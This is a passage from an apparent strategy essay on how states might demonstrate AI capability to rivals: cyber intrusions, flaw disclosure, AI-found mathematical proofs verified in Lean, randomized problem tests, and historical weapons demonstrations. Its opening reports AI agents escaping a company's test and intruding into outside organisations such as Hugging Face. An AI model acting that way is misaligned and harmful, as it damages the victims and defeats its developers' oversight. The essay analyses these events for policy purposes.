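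These cases come close to Jervis's idea of an index, because the companies had not planned the intrusions and had good reason to wish they hadn't happened. Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI announced that its own agents were probably behind it, so a foreign analyst does not have to rely entirely on the company that built the models. A human team would also struggle to imitate hundreds of agents working at once. The analyst would still want to know how strong the victims' defences were, and none of the victims was a hostile government's classified network.

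A threat can coerce a rival only if the rival believes that complying will keep it safe. The incidents are persuasive evidence of a country's AI capability, but they also show that its companies cannot always keep their agents inside a test. The rival may therefore have little reason to trust that country's promises of restraint.

### Giving the rival a list of its flaws

In a milder variant, the leading state uses its AI to find flaws in software the rival uses, without breaking into the rival's networks. It then gives the rival a list of the flaws, with enough detail to confirm each one. Neuman and Poznansky suggest that disclosing a flaw quietly, without any threat, could show goodwill and still give the rival a better idea of the sender's capabilities. It might also partly address Chinese officials' complaint about Mythos Preview, that China needed such models to protect its own infrastructure.

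A long list of software flaws would be better evidence of AI than a single intrusion. Human experts can find a serious flaw, but they would have trouble finding 500 in a month, especially in Chinese or Russian software that few foreigners have studied. The rival could test every entry on its own machines and count the false ones. Intelligence services stockpile flaws, so the rival should give more weight to flaws in code its developers wrote last month than to ten-year-old flaws.

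The list does not prove that the leading state can enter the rival's networks. A flaw in a program may be useless against a network with other protections, so this version is weaker evidence of what the leading state could do in a war. Handing over the list also makes the rival safer, so a state that wanted leverage would be tempted to share the trivial flaws and keep the serious ones, and the rival's engineers would probably notice. If both countries run the same software, the leading state would have to repair its own copies first, or it would be giving the rival a list of targets.

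### When the rival takes it for preparation

The rival cannot reliably tell a demonstration from the first stage of an attack. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* explains that spying and attacking through a network differ technically in the payload, meaning what the intruder's software does once inside. A government that finds foreign software in its grid may therefore misjudge the software's purpose and act on the mistake.

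Washington and Beijing each already assume that the other's intrusions are meant to prepare for an attack. American officials read Volt Typhoon as preparation for a war over Taiwan. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng 2026, Global Times) reports that in August 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time, and of placing capabilities there for "potential large-scale destructive operations in the future". A private message that "we got in and did no harm" would reach a government that has been making such accusations for some time. The message might calm its leaders, since an attacker would hardly announce itself, or they might decide that the two accesses the state admitted to were a distraction from the ones it meant to use.

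Researchers disagree about how dangerous such a mistake would be. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) describes a "palpable fear" among academics that cyberspace favours the attacker and invites accidental escalation, though its title suggests a less alarming view. The choice of target probably matters more than the general argument. Getting into a transport ministry's email would embarrass the rival. Getting into the systems that control its nuclear weapons would impress it far more, but no demonstration is worth the risk of persuading the rival that it is about to lose the ability to retaliate.

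### The legal position

International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, and governments disagree about whether merely entering a foreign network violates sovereignty. Britain has said that no specific rule forbids it, while France takes a stricter view. A thesis by McDade at the US Naval Postgraduate School found that neither international law nor national policy requires a government to acknowledge its cyber operations, though doing so may sometimes serve its interests.

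Adding a demand weakens the state's legal case. International law forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide, and the UN Charter forbids threats of force. The state might have defended its access as ordinary espionage, but that becomes harder once its diplomats threaten consequences unless the rival changes its policy. Whether a threatened cyberattack would count as force depends mainly on how much physical harm it would do. The United States has also endorsed a UN norm against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime, as Libicki notes in his 2018 article. The norm is not binding, and it concerns damage more than entry, but a threat to switch off a power grid would be hard to reconcile with it.

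Most of these problems go away if the rival consents to the test. It could build a network for the purpose, finish it the night before, and invite the leading state's AI to break in within a day. The rival would then have chosen the target, the leading state could not use stockpiled access, and its human experts would have little time to prepare. But the rival would have to want to know the answer, and a government that preferred to keep dismissing the AI as weak could decline.

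## Solving open scientific problems

A leading state can also publish the answer to a question that scientists have failed to answer. It gives up no secret access, and the rival does not have to agree to a test. In mathematics, the rival can confirm the answer without trusting the leading state's account of how it was found.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

Suppose the rival multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a 600-digit number, then asks the leading state for the primes. Nobody has published a way to find them on existing computers within a lifetime. But the rival can check an answer in under a second by multiplying the numbers it receives.

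Some famous open problems work the same way. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says roughly that any map built from polynomials can be reversed if it meets a certain condition. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented the counterexample in July 2026 and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician calculates one determinant to see that the map meets the condition, then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place.

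Most open problems ask for a proof that something holds in every case, so experts have to check the argument line by line. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own research, needed thirty referees to grade 39 proofs in its second round. A suspicious government would also have to trust the referees.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is software that does most of the reading needed to check a proof. In Lean, the proof assistant used for the 2026 results, the author writes the theorem as code, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib, and then writes the proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, the rules of logic and three standard axioms. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however many failed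 attempts came before it.

Someone could still cheat by proving an easier theorem that looks like the hard one, redefining a term to make the theorem trivial, or adding the conclusion as an axiom. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against these tricks. The person checking supplies their own copy of the statement, and Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement from the permitted axioms. That person still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment it runs in.

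Trust in a proof checker can be misplaced. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits presented a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, only a few lines long, that the checker Lean had accepted. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug that allowed this affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since patched it. The best defence is to run several checkers written by different people. A government that distrusted all of them could write its own.

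The largest trial of this method so far came on November 20, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable version. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Alpöge could not have altered the statement of the hypothesis to suit his argument, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

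Outsiders can check the proof themselves, and a laboratory in Beijing could do so without Anthropic's help. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he compiled all 175,187 files on his university's servers without an error, and he published the scripts he used. Within a week, a group at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted the shorter version in a five-hour run.

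*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) points out that the announcement came in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut. A rival government has little reason to discount the claim for its timing, as it normally would, because the share price has no effect on whether the proof compiles.

### What the checkers leave open

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the original problem. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) includes a January discussion of a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, in which one participant thought the formal statement behind the claim was wrong.

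OpenAI's claim in September to have solved the same problem was much stronger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Stan (2026) complained in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had announced the result to reporters on a call without providing a proof. OpenAI then published a written argument and a Lean version.

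The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove the two in which the flow breaks down, using a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid. The official rules allow such a force, but the proof doesn't cover the case without one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published version narrowed the claim.

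In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on the case without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the paper. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. An analyst who had heard only that "AI solved Navier–Stokes" could easily confuse the two results and trust the second as much as the first.

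Checking a proof in Lean does not show who found it. OpenAI says that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the result. But people told different groups of agents which version of the problem to try, moved agents from other problems once a related problem had been solved, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that the paper itself acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

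The agents may also have had unintended help from Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been closing in on the problem, partly with OpenAI's own chatbot. Buckmaster believes OpenAI learned of their approach, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, but concedes it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve the model. Scientific American reported that the proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

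Both teams built on years of work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the pair had a way to produce the breakdown, but not yet with a smooth enough force. Martin Hairer, a leading mathematician, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next prize problem to be solved. So a foreign analyst can be sure the theorem is true without knowing how big a step the AI took by itself.

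Alpöge, the mathematician who says he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, gave Claude much of the credit, though he was best placed to claim it himself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and says he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. Such admissions can hurt a mathematician's reputation, which makes them more credible, but Alpöge also has an interest in promoting Claude because he works for the company that sells it.

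A hidden team of experts is a much less plausible explanation for a solved scientific problem than for a break-in. Several governments employ people who could get into a foreign ministry's network, but none is known to employ people who can prove the Riemann hypothesis on demand.

### How often the models succeed

Famous proofs may also be successes selected from among failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao made this complaint about AI results in general. Companies also often leave out the cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

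Benchmarks fix the list of problems in advance. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with known answers, written for Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", a September 2026 article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI paid to create the original FrontierMath, so a rival might discount this score somewhat.

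The same model did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he thought both hard and important. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, each with one attempt per problem, $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

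Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 in total, for more than $220,000. If a company had announced those five proofs without mentioning the rest, its announcement would have been true but very misleading.

The 3% may understate what the models can do, because the $300 also had to cover writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the argument took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A state that wants to impress rivals with a single result can also spend far more than the benchmark did. NPR estimated that the Navier–Stokes proof cost OpenAI $6 million to $10 million in computing.

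Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29. Many of these solutions came from a single release on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

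This was an improvement on August, when OpenAI announced ten results and Willison (2026) remarked that it had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. It is still not a success rate, because one family can cover several problems and OpenAI decided what was significant. OpenAI also kept its prompts private. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

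Errors surfaced within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error and revised 14 others. That is about 2% of the total, but mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest, and only some of the proofs came with Lean versions. Another manuscript claims that a certain function has no zeros in a particular region, which also follows from the Riemann hypothesis. The November proof therefore implies that the claim is true, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's argument for it works.

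The number of results is better evidence of AI than any one of them. A secretive institute might conceivably have kept one great proof secret, but it is hard to imagine one keeping several hundred, in fields from geometry to mathematical logic, and then letting a company publish them all in one day.

### Two claims that fell apart

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that he marked a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

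The answers were correct and anyone could check them, but the claim failed because a good search tool with no mathematical ability could have produced the same list. A government planning a demonstration should therefore first pay for a long literature search, ideally by mathematicians who want to find existing solutions.

The enzyme dispute of September 2026 was about how much of a discovery could be attributed to AI. Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?", that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Another laboratory could test whether the enzymes work as described, but it could not tell from the enzymes how much of the idea came from Claude and how much from the Copenhagen group.

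AI companies have difficulty settling disputes like this because scientists type unpublished work into their products. A state could avoid this difficulty by using a model that had never trained on users' conversations and depositing a fingerprint of the finished model with a third party before anyone chose the question.

### Letting the rival pick the problems

A state could prepare for a demonstration by solving problems in secret and then pretending that its AI had solved them on the day. The rival can defeat this by choosing the problems. If the state has already solved 30% of the eligible problems and the rival picks five at random, the chance that the state has answers to all five is

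0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24%.

This assumes that the pool is large, that the state cannot solve any of the others in time, and that it must solve all five to pass. A small pool makes cheating slightly harder. If the rival drew from Bloom's 68 problems and the state had solved 20 of them, its chance of passing would be 0.15%.

Officials also have to pick the problems at random. If they chose the five most famous, they would get the ones the state was most likely to have prepared. If the state had already solved 80% of the problems they might plausibly name, it would pass 33% of the time.

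An honest state would usually fail such a test too, because a genuine system that could solve 60% of the pool would solve all five problems only 8% of the time. Setting more problems and lowering the pass mark is better. In the table, the genuine system solves each problem with probability 60%, the impostor has prepared 30% of the pool, and the rival starts out 20% confident that the system is genuine.

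| Pass mark | Genuine system passes | Impostor passes | Likelihood ratio | Rival's belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 0.24% | 32 | 89% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 34% | 3% | 11 | 73% |
| At least 10 of 20 | 87% | 5% | 18 | 82% |

With 20 problems, the honest state can expect to pass, and a pass is still strong evidence. A failure would lower the rival's belief in the claimed lead to about 3%.

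Picking problems at random only guards against answers prepared in advance. A time limit is also needed, to stop a state from using human experts who start work once they hear the questions. Astra worked for 15 and 16 hours on its two solutions in Epoch AI's benchmark run. A three-day limit would leave room for that, but would be far too short for almost any human team to solve problems that have resisted experts for decades. The limit would also catch a state that overstates its capability because its AI did solve 30% of the pool, but only over many months and at enormous cost.

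First Proof came close to such a test. In its first round, in February 2026, mathematicians published ten problems from their own work whose solutions they had not shared. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company ran an internal model on all ten. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, credits OpenAI with solving five. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and referees passed at least one proof for seven of the ten problems.

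Problems that the rival has already solved are certain to have solutions, while open problems may not. But a leading state whose AI can break into computers might steal the solutions, so the rival would be wise to keep them only on paper.

The rival can also give the same problems to its own best model, in private and on the same budget. Epoch AI has published the whole testing system for its Erdős problems, and the full run with Astra cost roughly $20,000. A Chinese ministry could repeat the run with Chinese models to measure directly how far they trail Astra, if they do. It would have to leave out any problem whose solution had appeared before those models finished training.

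### Biology, materials and weapons

Checking a new drug or alloy requires another laboratory to make and test it, because no computer program can check it quickly. This can take months, and a failure may only mean that the laboratory's technicians did something differently.

Even discoverers can be wrong about what they have made. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the published X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new.

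A rival government can easily check an answer in these fields if it has already done the experiment and kept the result secret. Biologists have run a contest this way since 1994. Laboratories work out the three-dimensional shapes of some proteins and delay publication while competitors try to predict them. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the shapes almost exactly in 2020, few specialists asked whether the company had cheated. A rival government could run the same kind of test with its own unpublished measurements.

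Proving a result with military uses often means giving it away. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography. Publishing such a weakness is convincing, but it also shows every government which codes to stop using.

The 600-digit number in the earlier example has this problem in a milder form. Much of the world's encryption depends on nobody being able to factor numbers of that size. A state that returned the two primes would reveal nothing about its method, but the rival would start replacing its encryption the same day. The demonstration would still be worthwhile if the replacement took years, or if the state had already copied the encrypted traffic it wanted to read.

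### From theorems to power

A rival can accept all of these proofs and still ask how they affect its security. The Navier–Stokes result will not improve any aircraft or submarine. It concerns an idealised, infinitely divisible fluid, whereas real fluids consist of molecules, and it has no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine. Mathematicians already assumed the Riemann hypothesis in many of their papers.

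Success in mathematics may also overstate how well an AI would do at work where mistakes take longer to appear and do more damage. Lean can check a proof instantly and reliably, which makes the proof persuasive to a rival but also helps the AI find it. Thousands of agents can try bad ideas with little consequence because Lean rejects the failures. An engineer designing a torpedo or an officer planning a blockade has no such checker.

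Research ability helps a state achieve nearly everything else it wants. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. A system that can keep thousands of agents working towards one goal for 88 hours may also be able to use them to develop a radar or a better AI model. If it can improve AI, the leading state's advantage might grow rather than shrink, and the rival would have to worry more about the gap in two years than the gap today.

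The strength of the reply probably depends on how easily each field can check its results. Software is close to mathematics in this respect, since developers can test a program and attackers can see whether they got into a network. Much of AI research is also easy to check, because developers can train a small model and measure its performance. On this view, a rival that sees AI solving hundreds of open problems should become more worried about the security of its networks and the pace of AI progress, but only slightly more worried about the leader's navy.

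The Soviet Union had some of the best mathematicians in the world and still fell far behind the United States in computers and consumer goods. It did turn its science into hydrogen bombs and rockets, for which the state supplied the factories, materials and money. A rival judging an AI that can do research would have to work out which of these the leading state can supply, and how soon. The rival could not learn this from a mathematical proof.

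## Military exercises, weapons tests and use in combat

A government that accepts an AI's mathematical proof may still doubt that the same system would help win a battle. The leading state could try to remove that doubt by demonstrating a weapon, holding a military exercise or using AI in a war.

### Displays, exercises and operations

In a scripted display, such as a parade or a planned test, the state arranges everything the audience sees. At an air parade in 1955, the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 Bison bombers in a way meant to suggest a much larger fleet, as Mahnken recounts in *Selective Disclosure* (2020). Americans believed it, and the resulting fear of a "bomber gap" helped the US Air Force get money for more bombers, so the display left the Soviet Union worse off.

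An exercise proves more if the opponent is free to try to win. In 2002 the US military ran a war game called Millennium Challenge, in which a retired general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping and "sank" 16 American warships with missiles and small boats. The organisers then refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do, and he stepped aside in protest. A foreign observer could have learned a lot from the game before the restrictions but very little afterwards.

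Unlike in an exercise, the enemy in a real operation is trying to survive and sunk ships can't be put back into play, but the state still chooses whom to fight and when.

More credible tests are also riskier for the state that runs them. A state that controls a test can prevent accidents and hide its weaknesses, but it can also rig the result. To convince a rival that the test was not rigged, the state has to give some of that control to people who want the test to fail.

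Carter's essay on Chinese deterrence, *Reading the Tea Leaves*, describes a similar progression. A state can show its capability through parades, demonstrations for foreign attachés and exercises with observers. Limited military action is among the most convincing ways to show that the state is also willing to fight.

Even combat results need checking. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot missiles had intercepted 41 of 42 Iraqi Scuds. GAO, Congress's investigative agency, later found the strongest kind of evidence that a warhead was destroyed in only about 9% of engagements.

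### The 1945 proposal to demonstrate the atomic bomb

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project asked their government to reveal the weapon without killing anyone. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The scientists hoped that if the United States showed the weapon but did not use it, other countries would trust it when it proposed international control.

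The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked four leading physicists for their view on using the atomic bomb. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", but they recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China that work on the bomb was well advanced.

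*Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) points out that the panel had a different audience in mind from the Chicago scientists. The scientists wanted to impress allies, above all the Soviet Union, before arms control talks, while the panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither the panel nor the Interim Committee, which handled policy on the bomb, seriously considered the recommendations on international control. The Nuclear Museum adds that the committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning.

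Officials also had practical objections, and The Spectator (1959) gives two. A successful test in New Mexico could not guarantee that the next bomb would explode when dropped from an aircraft, and a dud would have been worse than no demonstration. If the Americans named the place in advance, Japan might move prisoners of war there.

Japanese leaders might also have failed to grasp the bomb's power. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting damage to inspect. An explosion over a mountain forest near Tokyo would have flattened and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide, and sceptics could have inspected the damage for weeks.

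Even the destruction of Hiroshima did not immediately settle whether the United States had an atomic bomb. The Japanese army gave its leaders an accurate account of the effects, but those leaders reportedly told the cabinet that a conventional bomb could have caused the explosion.

The Chicago scientists also argued that, if international control proved impossible, it would be better to leave other countries guessing whether the "thing does work", because they expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Stalin already knew about the project from spies, but proof that the bomb worked led him to greatly expand the Soviet programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. Soviet scientists exploded their first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

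### The Soviet observers at Bikini

The United States exploded atomic bombs before foreign observers at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946. The operation involved 242 ships, 42,000 personnel and 168 journalists, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). The US Navy mainly wanted to learn what the weapon did to ships, and the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* calls the foreign officials "somewhat of an afterthought". But the Truman administration may also have hoped that the tests would strengthen its position in talks with Moscow, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016).

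The two explosions used about a fifth of the American arsenal, which then held only about ten bombs (Wellerstein, *Operation Crossroads at 70*, 2016). Under the theory of costly signals, giving up that share should have impressed the audience, but the size of the arsenal was secret, so the audience could not tell how much the United States had given up.

The first bomb missed its aiming point by several thousand feet and sank only five ships. Journalists watching from 20 miles away saw most of the fleet still afloat and treated the bomb as almost a dud. The target ships had no crews, but a secret American assessment a few weeks later concluded that radiation would have killed everyone aboard any ship within a mile.

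One of the Soviet observers, Simon Peter Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. On the night after the second test, he spoke at length to Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-born American biologist, who recorded the conversation in his diary. An American memorandum, *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946), preserves the notes. Alexandrov said that the tests were a show to frighten the Soviets, that the first was a flop and the second a mistake because it had sunk only a few ships, and that the USSR was not afraid. Galtsoff replied that the planners had avoided sinking too many ships so that they could collect data. Alexandrov did not answer, but he conceded that the bomb was a very powerful weapon.

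Galtsoff suspected that Alexandrov was bluffing for the US government's benefit, because Alexandrov talked politics almost only with the two government employees he knew on board. Time reported that Alexandrov told journalists in San Francisco that the Soviet Union was preparing its own test and would probably invite observers. He denied the statement the next day. A Soviet official had good reason to belittle the bomb whatever he really thought of it, so Alexandrov's contempt is weak evidence that the demonstration failed.

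The observers' reports to Moscow would be better evidence. Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist, wrote a 110-page report, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, summarised it for Stalin. Wellerstein found that the Russian archives have released a summary but not the full report. The known record doesn't show that the Bikini tests changed Soviet plans, which already gave the bomb the highest priority.

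Observing the American tests at Bikini in 1946 helped the Soviet Union carry out its own first test and gave it a standard for judging the result. Soviet officials planning the test cited Meshcheryakov's experience at Bikini among his qualifications. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes Beria telephoning an observer who had been at Bikini, moments after the Soviet explosion in 1949, and shouting, "Did it look like the American one?"

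### Unveiling the F-117 and the B-2

The F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber reflected so little energy back to the radar that air defences struggled to find them. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon unveiled it on November 10, 1988. It displayed the B-2 publicly 12 days later.

Neither event was very surprising. The trade press had reported on research into stealth aircraft in 1975, and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced in 1980 that the new technology "alters the military balance significantly". It was an election year, and he was partly answering critics of the decision to cancel another bomber. Soviet experts could also judge the principle for themselves, because Lockheed's engineers had relied on equations published in Moscow by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev.

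But a photograph of an aircraft does not show how visible it is to radar. American engineers knew that a prototype was nearly undetectable because they had flown it against real Soviet equipment, while Soviet analysts had to work from the aircraft's shape, press leaks and whatever spies could buy. Mahnken writes that even the effectiveness of stealth in general remained unclear until the aircraft was used in combat.

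There is some evidence that Moscow changed its plans. Mahnken, citing a history by Peter Westwick, says that the Soviet military raised its air-defence budget by 8% a year after the United States deployed the F-117. If the increases began in 1983 and continued until the unveiling in November 1988, the budget had already grown by 47%, so the unveiling cannot explain why they began. Stealth may not explain it either, since the Soviet Union also faced new American cruise missiles and the low-flying B-1 bomber. Moscow also had only three years to act on anything it learned from the unveiling before the Soviet state dissolved.

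### The Gulf War as a demonstration

In January 1991 F-117s bombed Baghdad, one of the most heavily defended cities in the world, and Iraqi gunners did not hit any of them during the war. This gave foreign officers combat evidence of how well stealth worked against Soviet-made radars and missiles. The Air Force and Lockheed overstated the F-117's accuracy, reporting that about 80% of its bombs hit their targets, and GAO later put the figure between 41% and 60%. Even at the lower rate, countries with air defences like Iraq's were still vulnerable to the aircraft.

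Soviet theorists had expected a result like this. In the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the general staff, warned that accurate conventional weapons were approaching the destructive effect of nuclear ones. At the end of the Gulf War, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told parliament that the country's air defences needed a review. Other officers blamed the Iraqi crews rather than the equipment. Their explanation had some merit, because Iraq was a weak opponent that had let its enemies assemble forces nearby for five months. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, so it is impossible to know what the review would have changed.

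China made the clearer change after the 1991 Gulf War. Its army had weapons much like Iraq's, and many were older. In January 1993 the Chinese leadership adopted a new military strategy that required the armed forces to prepare for local wars "under modern, especially high-technology, conditions". M. Taylor Fravel, in his history of Chinese strategy *Active Defense* (2019), treats the Gulf War as the main reason for the change and attributes the two-year delay to divisions in the Communist Party after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989.

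Of these four cases, the Gulf War is the only one in which a rival that took no part, China, rewrote its strategy because of what it saw. The United States had not fought the war to impress China. China also responded by modernising its forces, and over the next three decades the People's Liberation Army became the US military's main rival.

### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots. Eight teams trained programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat using only its gun. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, 5–0. If the two had been equally good, the program would have had only about a 3% chance of winning all five rounds.

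The result was strong evidence of skill at a narrow task, under rules that suited the AI. The simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which in a real aircraft it would have to estimate from imperfect sensors. It was unaffected by acceleration or fear of collision, and it scored many of its hits in head-on passes that Air Force training rules forbid as too dangerous. Most modern air combat is also fought with missiles, often before the pilots can see each other.

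DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AI programs flew it 21 times from December 2022 to September 2023. This time the software had to obey the safety rules. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft closed at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights.

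The Pentagon announced the flights in April 2024 and would not say who had won. A foreign analyst could conclude that American software was able to fly a fighter safely near another aircraft, but not that it could beat a good pilot. The following month the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while the AI flew it. This suggested that his engineers thought a crash unlikely, but it gave little evidence of how well the AI would fight.

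The trials also did not prove that China was behind. In June 2021 the Chinese military's newspaper reported that an AI had beaten one of its best pilots in simulated combat. That claim was even harder for outsiders to check than DARPA's, because DARPA had streamed its trials live.

### Displays and operations in 2025 and 2026

On September 3, 2025, China held a military parade in Beijing to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War. It included drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Most of the unmanned systems went past on trucks, so the audience learned what they looked like but not whether they could find a target without help.

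Such parades can still influence a rival. Mahnken (2021), in an article also called *Selective Disclosure*, notes that China showed new missiles at parades in 2015 and 2019, and that the threat of very fast manoeuvring missiles led the Pentagon to look into costly new defences. The Pentagon could track missile tests by satellite and radar to see whether the missiles on parade worked, but it has no equivalent way to observe how a drone makes a decision.

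In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which, it said, a single soldier controlled a swarm of more than 200 drones. The size of a swarm is weak evidence of AI capability. In 2024 one computer controlled more than 10,000 drones in a light show over Shenzhen, but each drone in a light show follows a path fixed in advance. An analyst would learn more from seeing 20 drones divide up targets that were moved after take-off, while the enemy jammed their radios and shot some of them down.

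Ukraine has come closer to such a test in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, on more than 100 missions. After a human had chosen the target, the drones coordinated among themselves when to strike. A typical mission used three drones, and the largest had used eight. This is much better evidence than a film of 200 drones, because Russian troops were trying to stop the attacks, though Swarmer had an interest in publicising its successes.

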